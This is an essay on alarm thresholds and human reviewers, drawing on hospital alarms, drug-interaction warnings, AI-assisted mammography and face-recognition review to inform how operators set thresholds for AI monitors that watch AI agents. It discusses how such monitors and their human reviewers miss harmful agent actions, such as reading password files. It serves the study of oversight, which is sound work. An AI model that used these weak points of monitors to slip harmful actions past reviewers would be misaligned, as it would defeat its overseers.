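A hospital's alarm limit affects both false alarms and true but unneeded ones. Lowering the oxygen limit from 88% to 80% removes alarms for real but brief and shallow dips, and also some caused by a bad signal. An AI monitor's threshold works differently because its score usually measures how suspicious an action looks, not how much harm it would do. Suppose the monitor is built to detect agents that read password files. If it flags an agent that opened some other file, the alert is false, and a stricter threshold will probably remove it. If it flags an agent that read the passwords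 because an administrator had told it to, the alert is true but useless. The monitor may correctly assign a 99% probability that the agent read them, so even a very strict threshold will let the alert through while dropping less obvious cases of real theft.

To get rid of useless alerts, the operator has to change what the monitor looks for or show it the administrator's instructions. Useless alerts also affect a reviewer's skepticism differently from false alarms. A reviewer who sees many false alarms learns to doubt the monitor's accuracy, whereas seeing many useless alerts may lead a reviewer to think that reading password files is normally fine, which is more dangerous.

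### Changing the limits

Small changes in settings can greatly reduce the number of alarms. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* reports 88% fewer alarms with an oxygen limit of 80% than with one of 88%. Waiting 15 seconds before sounding the alarm cut the remainder by 71%, leaving three or four of every hundred original alarms. If unneeded alarms slow nurses' responses, such changes should speed them up.

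Hospitals that change their alarm settings tend to count alarms rather than time the responses. In a Yale New Haven Hospital case study published by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI, 2017), staff switched off the default alarms for extra heartbeats, and audible alarms fell from 210 to 48 over similar periods of observation. The observers recorded how staff responded to alarms, but the article gives only the counts. In *Reducing the Frequency of Pulse Oximetry Alarms at a Children's Hospital*, Berg, Johnson and Nyberg (2023) found that wider oxygen limits also reduced alarms, mainly those needing no action.

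The closest thing to a direct test comes from the hospital where Bonafide works. AHRQ's *Pediatric Patient Safety Learning Laboratory to Reengineer Continuous Physiologic Monitoring Systems*, a summary by the US government agency that funded the project, describes new default alarm limits on all the hospital's medical and surgical units. Alarm notifications fell by 21%, from 27.4 to 21.6 a day for each occupied bed, and response to alarms improved by 59%, though AHRQ does not specify whether that refers to speed or to the share of alarms answered. Six fewer alarms a day may not explain all of this improvement, because the hospital also trained its staff and started sending alarms to nurses' smartphones, which could speed up responses even without new limits.

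Elsewhere, the evidence of quicker responses comes mostly from nurses' own reports. Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026), a monitor manufacturer's summary of a 2020 study, describes a children's heart unit that cut notifications by 68% over three and a half years. Nurses were more satisfied and described responses as faster, and emergency calls and transfers to intensive care did not change. Nurses in a surgical unit also reported responding faster after learning to tailor alarms to each patient, according to AONL's *Surgical ICU improves alarm management practices* (2023). In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (2018), Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues tested software that prompted nurses to adjust alarm limits. The alarms it targeted fell by only 4.7%, yet fewer nurses reported that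 someone had ignored an important alarm. Such a small reduction seems unlikely to have ended anyone's alarm fatigue, and the software may have helped by making nurses think about their settings.

A reminder can also shorten response times. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, two groups of intensive-care nurses used the same framework for managing alarms, but only one group had a tool that reminded them of it. That group's response times fell by about 15% to 23%. An operator could try a similar reminder before changing an AI monitor's threshold.

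The only controlled experiment among these studies is less informative than it looks. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) asked 30 nurses and nursing assistants to care for mannequins in a simulator. Participants dealt with 68.9% of the 18 alarms under the default settings. When seven useless alarms were removed, they dealt with 86.7% of the remaining 11.

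Eight alarms required action in both conditions. With the default settings, participants handled about 12 alarms on average, so they could have handled all eight and ignored most of the rest. With the modified settings they handled between nine and ten, which could also include all eight. The percentage would rise either way, because the researchers had removed alarms that people were right to ignore. The fall in errors, from 9.5% to 2.6% of the alarms handled, and participants' lower workload ratings are more persuasive.

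### When drug warnings multiplied

An electronic records system can also warn doctors when they prescribe two drugs that may interact, and they can usually override the warning. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts after Conversion* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) examines what happened when Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own system with a commercial one in 2015.

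The old system used a short list of drug interactions chosen by the hospital's pharmacists and physicians. The new one used a much longer commercial list, and warnings that interrupted the doctor rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 prescriptions. Doctors had cancelled one of the two drugs after 100% of the most severe warnings under the old system, but did so after only 8.4% under the new one. For warnings of medium severity, the rate fell from 29.3% to 7.5%.

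Acceptance fell from 100% because the old system made it impossible to prescribe the most dangerous combinations and the new one let doctors continue, not because of a cry-wolf effect. The medium warnings are a fairer comparison, because doctors could override them in both systems. Acceptance fell from 31.7% to 17.9% for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin, and from 29.6% to 8.9% for the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole. The citalopram warnings also became more frequent, from 716 to 1,773 in six months, but doctors accepted fewer of them, 158 instead of 212.

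Even in this comparison, the number of warnings was not the only thing that changed. The old system warned doctors as soon as they chose a drug, made them respond to each warning separately and required a reason for overriding a medium one. The new system showed its warnings when the doctor was about to sign, when changing the prescription meant undoing more work. It showed them all together, and the doctor could dismiss them with one click.

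The hospital then made a change that in effect tested for alert fatigue. In March 2016 it hid the mildest warnings unless a doctor asked to see them, which halved the drug-interaction warnings that interrupted doctors. Acceptance of the most severe ones rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of the medium ones from 6.9% to 9.2%. Wright and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue is real but that the design of the system probably mattered more. The test was weaker than the halving suggests, because doctors also got warnings about allergies, doses and other matters. Counting those, the total fell only from 35 to 28 per 100 prescriptions. Wright and colleagues also suggest that doctors who have lost faith in a system may not regain it when it shows fewer warnings.

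The figures also give a rough estimate of what the hospital lost by hiding mild warnings. Doctors had accepted 6.2% of all the new system's interaction warnings, and 7.6% of the severe and medium ones. If half of all the warnings were mild, doctors had accepted about 5% of those. Hiding 100 mild warnings therefore meant about five fewer prescription changes for mild interactions, and two to four more in response to a similar number of more serious warnings. That is worthwhile if the more serious interactions are at least two or three times as dangerous as the mild ones, as they presumably are. An operator raising an AI monitor's threshold could make the same calculation, though an action with a low suspicion score could still do serious harm.

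These acceptance rates don't show whether the doctors were right, because many interactions are safe if someone monitors the patient, and the study did not measure harm. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* gives some idea of how often an override is a mistake. Between 2019 and 2021, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about very severe interactions. Pharmacists checked some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of those they checked. If these were typical, about 1,100 of the roughly 33,900 overrides warranted reconsideration, and the rest were defensible. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations, so their distrust of the warnings had not made them unwilling to reconsider.

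## Reading scans for rare cancers: more caution or better detection

Cancer screening is a better test of people's judgement than drug warnings are, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up can settle whether a reader was right. Researchers can then work out whether more doubtful readers have become better at telling cancers from healthy tissue or are only flagging more of both.

### Why people miss rare targets

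People are more likely to miss something they are searching for when it is rare. In a laboratory search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, which Kunar (2022) describes in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also seems to occur in hospitals. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a breast screening service over nine months. According to Kunar, the readers missed 30% of these cancers.

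Kunar attributes the effect to two changes. People give up a search sooner when they expect to find nothing, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target. Experiments usually find the second change, a stricter criterion, with little change in d′. Schwark and colleagues suggest in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. Suppose a reader with a d′ of 2 does this with 500 scans, 20 of which contain cancer. The reader will find about 10 of the cancers and raise about 11 false alarms. If half the scans contained cancer, the reader would find 84% of the cancers with the same strategy.

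A reader who became more skeptical of scans that look clear could find more cancers in two ways. Lowering c, the threshold for flagging a scan, from 1.0 to 0.6 would raise the number of cancers found from 10 to 13, but false alarms would rise from 11 to 26. Raising d′, the reader's ability to tell scans with cancer from those without, from 2 to 2.4 could let the reader find the same 13 cancers with no extra false alarms.

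The difference matters more in real screening, where cancer is rarer. In this example, the lower criterion adds about five false alarms for each extra cancer found. Wolfe puts the share of people with the disease in a North American screening population at about 0.4% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). At that rate, the same change in c adds about 50 false alarms for each extra cancer found. That may still be worthwhile, but a hospital should know that the extra cancers are found because readers flag more scans, not because they have become better at telling which scans show cancer.

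### Telling people they are doing badly

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tried to change how people search by lying to them about their performance. Sixty people with no medical training looked through 500 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), 20 of which had a cancer added. At four points, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing around 40%. Another group read that they were missing around 16.5%. These figures were unrelated to anyone's actual performance. A control group got no feedback.

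The praised group reported the most effort and motivation but made about as many errors as the controls. The discouraged group found more cancers than the controls (effect size 1.63) and raised more false alarms (effect size 1.29). Effect size here is Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and is unrelated to d′. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical member of the discouraged group found more cancers than about 95% of the controls and raised more false alarms than about 90% of them. The discouraged group's criterion became much more lenient, while d′ did not differ significantly between the groups.

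Four more experiments, each with 40 people, tested other ways of making people more careful. The table compares each treated group with its controls and gives effect sizes in brackets.

| | Misses | False alarms | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told they missed too many cancers | fewer (1.63) | more (1.29) | no clear change | more lenient (1.97) |
| Told they made too many errors of both kinds | no clear change (0.45) | more (1.03) | no clear change | more lenient (1.11) |
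| Signed a pledge, then searched for a letter | fewer (0.79) | no clear change | higher (1.05) | no clear change |
| Signed a pledge, then searched mammograms | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Read an appeal about the importance of screening | fewer (0.87) | no clear change (0.07) | no clear change | more lenient (0.69) |

The second row is evidence against the idea that general self-doubt makes people more accurate. These participants received feedback that they raised about three times as many false alarms as most people, and they went on to raise more false alarms than the controls. They also took longer to declare a scan clear, as did the discouraged group in the first experiment. The extra looking did not measurably raise d′ in either experiment, although a small gain could easily go undetected in groups of 20.

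Lying also seems unnecessary. The appeal in the last row was true, and it reduced misses without a measurable increase in false alarms. Its advantage over the lie is uncertain, because the two were not tested in the same experiment and a more lenient criterion should produce some extra false alarms. But an operator who deceives reviewers also risks being found out, and the reviewers may then disbelieve honest feedback too. None of these experiments included a monitor, so they don't show whether people who doubt themselves would rely on one more.

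Better detection of rare targets is possible, but it may depend more on who is searching. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested 141 students on a search where a tenth of the images contained a target. Five measures, including visual memory and performance when targets were common, explained more than half of the differences in accuracy. These measures predicted more hits without more false alarms. The better searchers also took longer before giving up. An operator choosing reviewers for AI alerts could test candidates on a short set of records, half of them harmful, instead of waiting to see how they perform on thousands of ordinary cases.

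A second reader can help as well. In an earlier experiment that Kunar describes, two people who examined a mammogram together became better at telling whether it showed cancer. Two people working separately also found more cancers, but because the pair needed less evidence to report one.

### Prompts in mock mammograms

Computer prompts act as a monitor by marking possible cancers on a scan. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people caught more cancers when a prompt marked the right place, but missed a large share when the prompt was wrong. Kunar calls this over-reliance, and in 2022 she tested whether changing when the prompt appeared could reduce it.

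Each participant searched 1,000 mammograms in each of two conditions, and 100 of each 1,000 contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of these, marked the wrong place in 20 and was absent in the other 20. A box also appeared on 225 of the 900 healthy images, so only about one box in five marked a cancer. That precision is low by laboratory standards but higher than in the AI example.

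| | Prompt shown at once | Prompt on request | Prompt shown at once (repeat) | Prompt after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 74% | 68% | 71% | 79% |
| Cancers missed | 26% | 32% | 29% | 21% |
| Missed despite a correct prompt | – | – | 6% | 11% |
| False alarms | 30% | 17% | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The first two columns come from an experiment with 19 participants, and the last two from another with 20. People who could ask for the prompt did so on only 34% of trials. They raised fewer false alarms because they seldom saw the wrong prompts, but they also seldom saw the correct ones. When they did ask, a wrong prompt on a healthy image misled them more often than when prompts were shown automatically. Leaving people free to ignore the monitor therefore made them use it less but did not make them better at judging its prompts.

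People did better when they answered before seeing the prompt. Misses fell from 29% to 21%, and almost all of the improvement came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. When there was no box, the two conditions did not differ significantly. When the box was right, people missed more cancers if they had answered first, perhaps because they stuck to their first answer. A better monitor would produce more correct boxes and fewer wrong ones, so the advantage of answering first might disappear.

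The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because participants answered only "present" or "absent" and did not point to the cancer. They spent about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.25 seconds on the first, so they probably didn't search the image again. Some may have changed their answer to "present" because they believed the misplaced box, which Kunar's experiment counted as finding the cancer.

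The signal detection results support this suspicion. Overall d′ did not differ significantly between the conditions in either experiment, while the criterion c was more lenient when the prompt came later. For prompts on request, the reported change in c is hard to reconcile with the error rates, because these participants missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as people with a stricter criterion would. It is safer to rely on the error rates here, since Kunar traces the change in c to images with a wrong prompt.

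In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the box with a message beside the image. Across four experiments, 152 people each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The aid flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the healthy images. The message on flagged images was "Cancer Present" for some participants and the less certain "Cancer Likely" for others. In two of the experiments, every unflagged image also had a message ("Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely"), and in the other two, unflagged images had none.

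Participants missed more cancers when every image had a message, with an explicit all-clear on unflagged images, and the gap in detection between flagged and unflagged cancers grew. False alarms did not change with the frequency or wording of the messages, but in all versions participants raised more of them when the aid wrongly flagged a healthy image. They were far less willing to report a cancer on an unflagged image, which is a shift in the decision criterion, c. An AI monitor's interface that labels unflagged actions "safe" could similarly lead reviewers to miss more harmful actions.

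Participants relied less on the aid when it used the uncertain wording "Cancer Likely", which reduced the gap between flagged and unflagged images, but their judgement did not improve. With "Cancer Present", d′ was higher, and participants missed the fewest cancers overall when that message appeared on flagged images and the rest were blank. The comparison is less secure because, in the experiment that used "Cancer Likely" on flagged images only, people missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

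On average, between 61% and 68% of the images participants reported contained a cancer, compared with 18% of the images the aid flagged. People can evidently discount many false alarms and still trust the aid too much when it flags nothing.

Honest warnings have had mixed results. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), Kunar and Watson found that a mild warning about the prompts had no effect, while a stronger one reduced over-reliance. But the University of Warwick describes another of Kunar's experiments in which people who knew how accurate the AI was had lower sensitivity and more false alarms than those who didn't. In the sonar experiment, knowing the monitor's false-alarm rate reduced copying without improving d′. Giving reviewers an accuracy figure may only change how much they defer to the machine.

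### Radiologists who received wrong results

Trained radiologists know what healthy tissue looks like, so they should be harder to mislead. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) with 27 radiologists, who rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

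According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped most clearly against wrong alerts, where the suggested rating was too high. In those cases, Dratsch and colleagues measured an average bias of 4.0 in inexperienced readers, 2.4 in moderately experienced ones and 1.2 in very experienced ones.

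These figures don't include readings without AI. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays first without AI and then with invented AI results in three later sessions. The results labelled four cancers "normal" and eight healthy X-rays "abnormal". Radiologists missed 2.7% of those cancers without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the wrong label. They called for follow-up on 51.4% of those healthy X-rays without AI and between 80.5% and 86.0% with the wrong label. Wrong alerts and wrong all-clears were both harmful, but the analysis covered only five radiologists, so there were just 20 readings of the four cancers in each session.

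Radiologists in this experiment went along with more of the AI's wrong alerts when they believed the hospital would keep the AI result in the patient's file (86.0%) than when they believed it would delete the result (80.5%). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with an AI on record feels legally safer. A reviewer could privately distrust an alert and confirm it anyway. Lowering the threshold would then produce more unnecessary interventions instead of closer inspection.

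In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a real AI system that searches brain scans for bulging blood vessels. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without it, and half of the scans had a false alert. Three inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely flagged vessels as certainly clear without the AI, but only 23% with it. The number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended for these false findings rose from 9 to 21. Three very experienced readers rated 63% as certainly clear either way.

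With the same system, the inexperienced readers' detection of real aneurysms rose from 69% to 100%, so withholding its alerts from them would have been a mistake. Their comments also show how a lenient threshold might affect trust in the system when it raises no alert. Many readers assumed that the manufacturer had set the software to catch nearly everything, and worried little about aneurysms it might have missed. The experiment included no such misses, so it could not test whether this confidence was dangerous.

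### Wrong alerts compared with wrong silences

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) did test both errors in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system had missed 14 of the cancers and raised false alerts on 14 healthy cases. For the cancers it missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. For the healthy cases with false alerts, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI, up from 21% without it.

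| | Healthy cases with a wrong alert | Cancers with a wrong silence or all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein: five radiologists | called for follow-up: 51% → 81–86% | missed: 3% → 21–33% |
| Kim: three inexperienced readers | rated certainly clear: 63% → 23% | not tested |
| Kim: three very experienced readers | rated certainly clear: 63% → 63% | not tested |
| Taib: ten readers, median 14 years' experience | recalled: 79% → 61% | missed: 29% → 61% |

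Experience seems to protect readers much better from false alerts than from missed cancers. An experienced reader can look at a marked spot and recognise a harmless loop in a blood vessel, but when a cancer is unmarked, the reader has no particular spot to reconsider. Bernstein and colleagues cite an older mammography study with a similar result, in which 46% of readers without a computer aid recognised certain cancers, compared with 21% of those whose aid had missed them.

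Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes the better performance on false alerts as a sign that readers' skepticism was reasonably well calibrated. But the readers may instead have adopted a stricter criterion in the second round, since they recalled fewer of the healthy cases and fewer of the missed cancers. Perhaps they stopped reporting spots they noticed but the AI hadn't marked. The AI session also always came second, so some of the change could be due to seeing the cases again.

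Eye-tracking only modestly supports the idea that readers stopped looking. On cancers the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, a drop of about 6%. A narrower search does harm when the cancer is somewhere the AI did not mark, but it isn't necessarily harmful overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI while spending less time on the rest of the breast.

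Taib and colleagues recommend setting thresholds to avoid misses, since readers may dismiss false alerts. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they add that this should not increase the number of prompts, because cases with four or more prompts took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. A lower threshold means more prompts, so only a better monitor could reduce misses without adding prompts. As in baggage screening, the lower threshold would help by leaving fewer problems unmarked, whether or not it made readers more skeptical.

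All these experiments contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and two deliberately built trust by showing readers correct results first. None compared a lenient threshold with a strict one, so they can't show how readers would behave after months of mostly false alerts.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) describes something closer to a skeptical reviewer. A person gave a second opinion after either an AI or another person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given that opinion. Second readers also dismissed a few of the AI's correct alerts. At the chosen threshold, the AI detected cancer as well as human readers did but raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower with the AI first (80.8%) than with a person first (85.0%). The second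 readers' willingness to overrule the AI helped, but it did not make up for the extra errors they had to correct.

The threshold could also affect readers by changing how rare cancer is among the scans they see. In AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Wolfe describes an AI that could catch every cancer in a test set while flagging half of the healthy scans. If radiologists read only the flagged scans, they would have about half as many to read, but the share with cancer would rise only from 0.4% to 0.8%, which is still low enough for the low-prevalence effect. To raise the share to 10%, the AI would have to catch every cancer while flagging no more than about 3.6% of healthy scans.

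## Face recognition: stricter thresholds leave reviewers harder errors

The false alarms that remain at a strict threshold are the harmless cases that the monitor scores as most likely to be problems, and they may also fool a human reviewer. The gauge experiment could not show this, because the experimenters decided which trials would have a false alarm.

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this with face recognition. They asked 801 people without formal training to judge photographs that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched as the same person. The stricter the threshold that a wrong match had passed, the more often people accepted it. Reviewers never saw the algorithm's decision, so neither trust nor automation bias can explain the result.

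### How the researchers chose the wrong matches

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, typically 128 to 512 of them (Carragher and Hancock, 2022, *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*). It declares two photographs a match if their lists are similar enough. When police search for a suspect, a match is an alert, and a match between two different people is a false alarm. At an automatic passport gate, the same error lets an impostor through.

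To compare algorithms from different vendors, Edakoth and colleagues described each threshold by its false-match rate, the share of pairs of different people that the algorithm matches. This is the false-alarm rate F. They then sorted the wrong matches into three bands by how similar the algorithm rated the two faces. Pairs in the least strict band passed a threshold with a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, but not one with a rate of 1 in 10,000. The middle band covered rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the strictest band, which held the most similar pairs, covered rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

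About 200 people reviewed the output of each of the four algorithms. Each person judged twelve pairs: three wrong matches from each band, and three pairs that showed the same person. They answered on a seven-point scale, from certain that the photographs showed different people to certain that they showed the same person. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different people".

### What the reviewers accepted

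| | Least strict band | Middle band | Strictest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches that reviewers accepted | 8.5% | about 10% | 21% |
| Reviewers' sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.70 | 1.24 |
| Reviewers' criterion (c) | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Reviewers' detection rate fell from about 91% to 79%, with most of the decline between the middle and strictest bands. Their error rate therefore more than doubled, which the paper's discussion wrongly describes as the detection rate falling by more than half. Even at 79%, people with no training still provide a useful check.

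The drop in c in the strictest band follows from how c is calculated. The researchers used the same true matches for every band, and reviewers accepted 67% of them. With the hit rate fixed, any rise in the false-alarm rate lowers both d′ and c, and c falls by half as much as d′. Edakoth and colleagues interpret the drop as reviewers becoming readier to accept a match, but reviewers judged pairs from all three bands without being told which was which, so they had little opportunity to apply a different standard to each.

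This could mislead an operator who lowers a threshold to make reviewers more skeptical. Reviewers would then reject a larger share of the false alarms, and their measured criterion would be stricter, as the operator hoped. But both changes could happen simply because the lower threshold added easier false alarms to the queue.

The 67% also shows that reviewers can discard many true matches. Suppose a strict threshold passes 1,000 true matches and 10 wrong ones. Reviewers who performed like those in the experiment would remove about 8 of the wrong matches but also discard about 330 of the true ones. Trained reviewers who knew that most of the matches were right would presumably discard fewer.

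### Why fewer errors can still get through

Raising the threshold removes the wrong matches with the lowest similarity scores. If people judge faces partly by the same features as the algorithm, these are mostly pairs a person would have recognised as different anyway, and the close lookalikes remain. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, had already predicted that wrong matches at secure settings would be rare and harder for people to detect.

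Because they are rare, the stricter setting can still be much safer overall. Suppose an algorithm compares a million pairs of different people. With a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, it sends 1,000 wrong matches to reviewers. Of these, 900 fall in the least strict band, 90 in the middle band and 9 in the strictest, and one is so similar that it lies beyond all three. Suppose reviewers accept that last one as often as those in the strictest band. The expected number of wrong matches they accept is then

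900 × 8.5% + 90 × 10.4% + 10 × 21% ≈ 88

A stricter threshold removes the first term, and a stricter one still removes the second as well.

| False-match rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches sent to reviewers | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong matches that reviewers accept | about 88 | about 11 | about 2 |
| Share accepted | 9% | 11% | 21% |

Going from the first setting to the last cuts the wrong matches sent to reviewers by a factor of 100, and the wrong matches they accept by a factor of about 42. Even if reviewers accepted all ten remaining wrong matches, that would be far fewer than the 88 they accept at the first setting. A stricter threshold only removes pairs from the queue, so it cannot increase the number of wrong matches reviewers accept as long as they judge each pair as they did before.

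Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings increase the risk in uses such as law enforcement. The calculation gives fewer total errors at strict settings, but the warning applies to anyone who assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors at every setting. An organisation that measured its reviewers at the lenient threshold would expect them to accept about one wrong match at the strict threshold, but they would actually accept about two.

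Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give a formula for this kind of overlap. They were studying computer aids for mammograms, but the same reasoning applies to any person and machine that judge the same cases separately:

P(both fail) = P(machine fails) × P(person fails) + covariance

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for the machine also tend to be hard for the person. Of the 1,000 wrong matches from the lenient threshold, the strict threshold still passes 1%, and reviewers accept 8.8%. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, both would occur on about 0.9 of the 1,000 pairs. The actual figure is about 2.1, and the difference of 1.2 is due to shared difficulty.

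The size of that difference depends on what the reviewer can see. In this experiment, people saw only the same two photographs as the algorithm. Reviewers who have information the monitor lacks, like the air traffic controllers who know that an aircraft is about to turn, should share fewer of its errors.

### Algorithms whose errors are easier to catch

The four algorithms were about equally accurate, and each rejected at most 1% of true matches at every setting. But the reported d′ and c imply that, in the strictest band, reviewers accepted about 17% of the wrong matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth. In the middle band there was no significant difference.

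If these figures are right, an algorithm with the lowest acceptance rate could make about 75% more wrong matches than the one with the highest, without more of them getting past the reviewers. Strigini and colleagues raised this possibility in general terms. They wanted to identify when a designer should accept a less effective machine because its errors differ more from a person's.

The figures are too uncertain to choose an algorithm by, though, because each comes from only three pairs of faces. If reviewers had accepted just one of an algorithm's three pairs about 36 points more often, that alone would produce the 12-point gap between the best and worst algorithms. With 200 people judging each pair, the figures show precisely how hard those pairs are, but another three pairs from the same algorithm might be easier or harder. The overall comparison between bands is more reliable because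 all four algorithms show the same decline, but it too is based on three pairs per band for each algorithm.

A reviewer who sees the algorithm's verdict may also fail to catch easy errors. In one of the five experiments by Carragher and Hancock, a simulated system made mistakes only on pairs of faces that people judge correctly more than 89% of the time. Participants who saw its decision before answering often failed to correct these mistakes and overruled many of its correct decisions. In all five experiments, help from a highly accurate system improved people's performance, but they never did as well as the system alone.

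### When reviewers see the algorithm's decision

Most real reviewers know that the software has declared a match. Barragan and colleagues measured the effect of knowing this, using random labels that participants believed came from an algorithm. People who saw no label wrongly accepted 14% of the pairs showing different people as matches. Another group wrongly accepted 21% when the label was "same person" and 16% when it was "different people".

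The label mattered more when the faces were harder to compare. When a digital mask covered the lower part of one face, people accepted 33% of the wrong pairs labelled "same person" and 13% of those labelled "different people". If close lookalikes have the same effect as masks, reviewers would rely more on the algorithm for the pairs that remain under a stricter threshold, and they would accept more than the 21% that Edakoth and colleagues measured. Nobody has tested that combination directly.

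Warning people that the algorithm could be wrong reduced the extra influence it had when faces were masked. But telling them to disregard it may not eliminate its influence. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people followed on-screen labels even when told to ignore them.

### From matched pairs to police searches

The photographs in the experiment were better than most that reviewers see at work, and three quarters of the pairs showed different people. Edakoth and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different". At a passport gate, nearly every match is correct, and research on rare targets suggests that people would let more of the wrong ones through. The European border agency requires gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of mismatches, according to Carragher and Hancock. That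 is the lenient end of the range in the experiment, but an impostor who looks for a lookalike's passport could produce a pair like those at the strict end.

A search of a large database is much more likely to turn up close lookalikes. In Britain, police compare a suspect's image with about 19 million photographs of people taken into custody. At a false-match rate of 1 in a million, a search of the whole database would return about 19 wrong matches. In practice many searches return nothing, so the software must use a stricter setting than any in the experiment. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do even worse at that setting, but they found too few such lookalikes in their own photographs to test this.

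An older study, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), suggests they are right. It tested people on lists of similar faces that software had selected from a large database of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists of adults. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students.

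Choosing reviewers for ability may help more than choosing them for experience. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport officers were no better on average than untrained people, but individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that algorithms agree most with the people who score highest on face recognition tests. Much of that agreement must come from pairs of faces that both the algorithms and these people judge correctly. It doesn't show whether the best reviewers also share the algorithm's errors, which matters more for oversight.

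Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police chiefs raised the match threshold after tests in 2024 showed more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The change greatly reduced this bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing investigative leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. The forces objected to getting too few matches, unlike the staff at Guam, who had restricted a warning that produced too many alerts.

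Of the roughly 25,000 searches now run each month, about 3,500 would return potential matches to review at the stricter setting, instead of 14,000. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of later tests relies on that review as a safeguard. A trained user and an investigating officer must both examine every potential match. If the pattern in the experiment holds, these reviewers will reject a larger share of the wrong matches at the lower threshold. But the lower threshold adds easier errors without removing any hard ones, so a person who closely resembles the suspect is no safer from being misidentified.

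The reason to prefer the lower threshold would be that it finds more true matches. The Home Office reports that, at the setting police now use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where the database contains them. The figures on the stricter setting don't separate correct matches from wrong ones, so we can't tell from them how many real leads the police lost.

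## AI monitors of AI agents and AI critics of AI answers

The user of an AI agent knows what they asked the agent to do, while someone comparing two photographs sees only what the face recognition software saw. That extra knowledge should help the user catch actions that go beyond the request. But in a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an automated classifier blocked 89%.

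Besides monitoring an agent's actions, an AI model can act as a critic, which points out possible flaws in an AI's answer to help a person decide whether to accept it. A critic raises a false alarm when it reports a flaw that isn't there.

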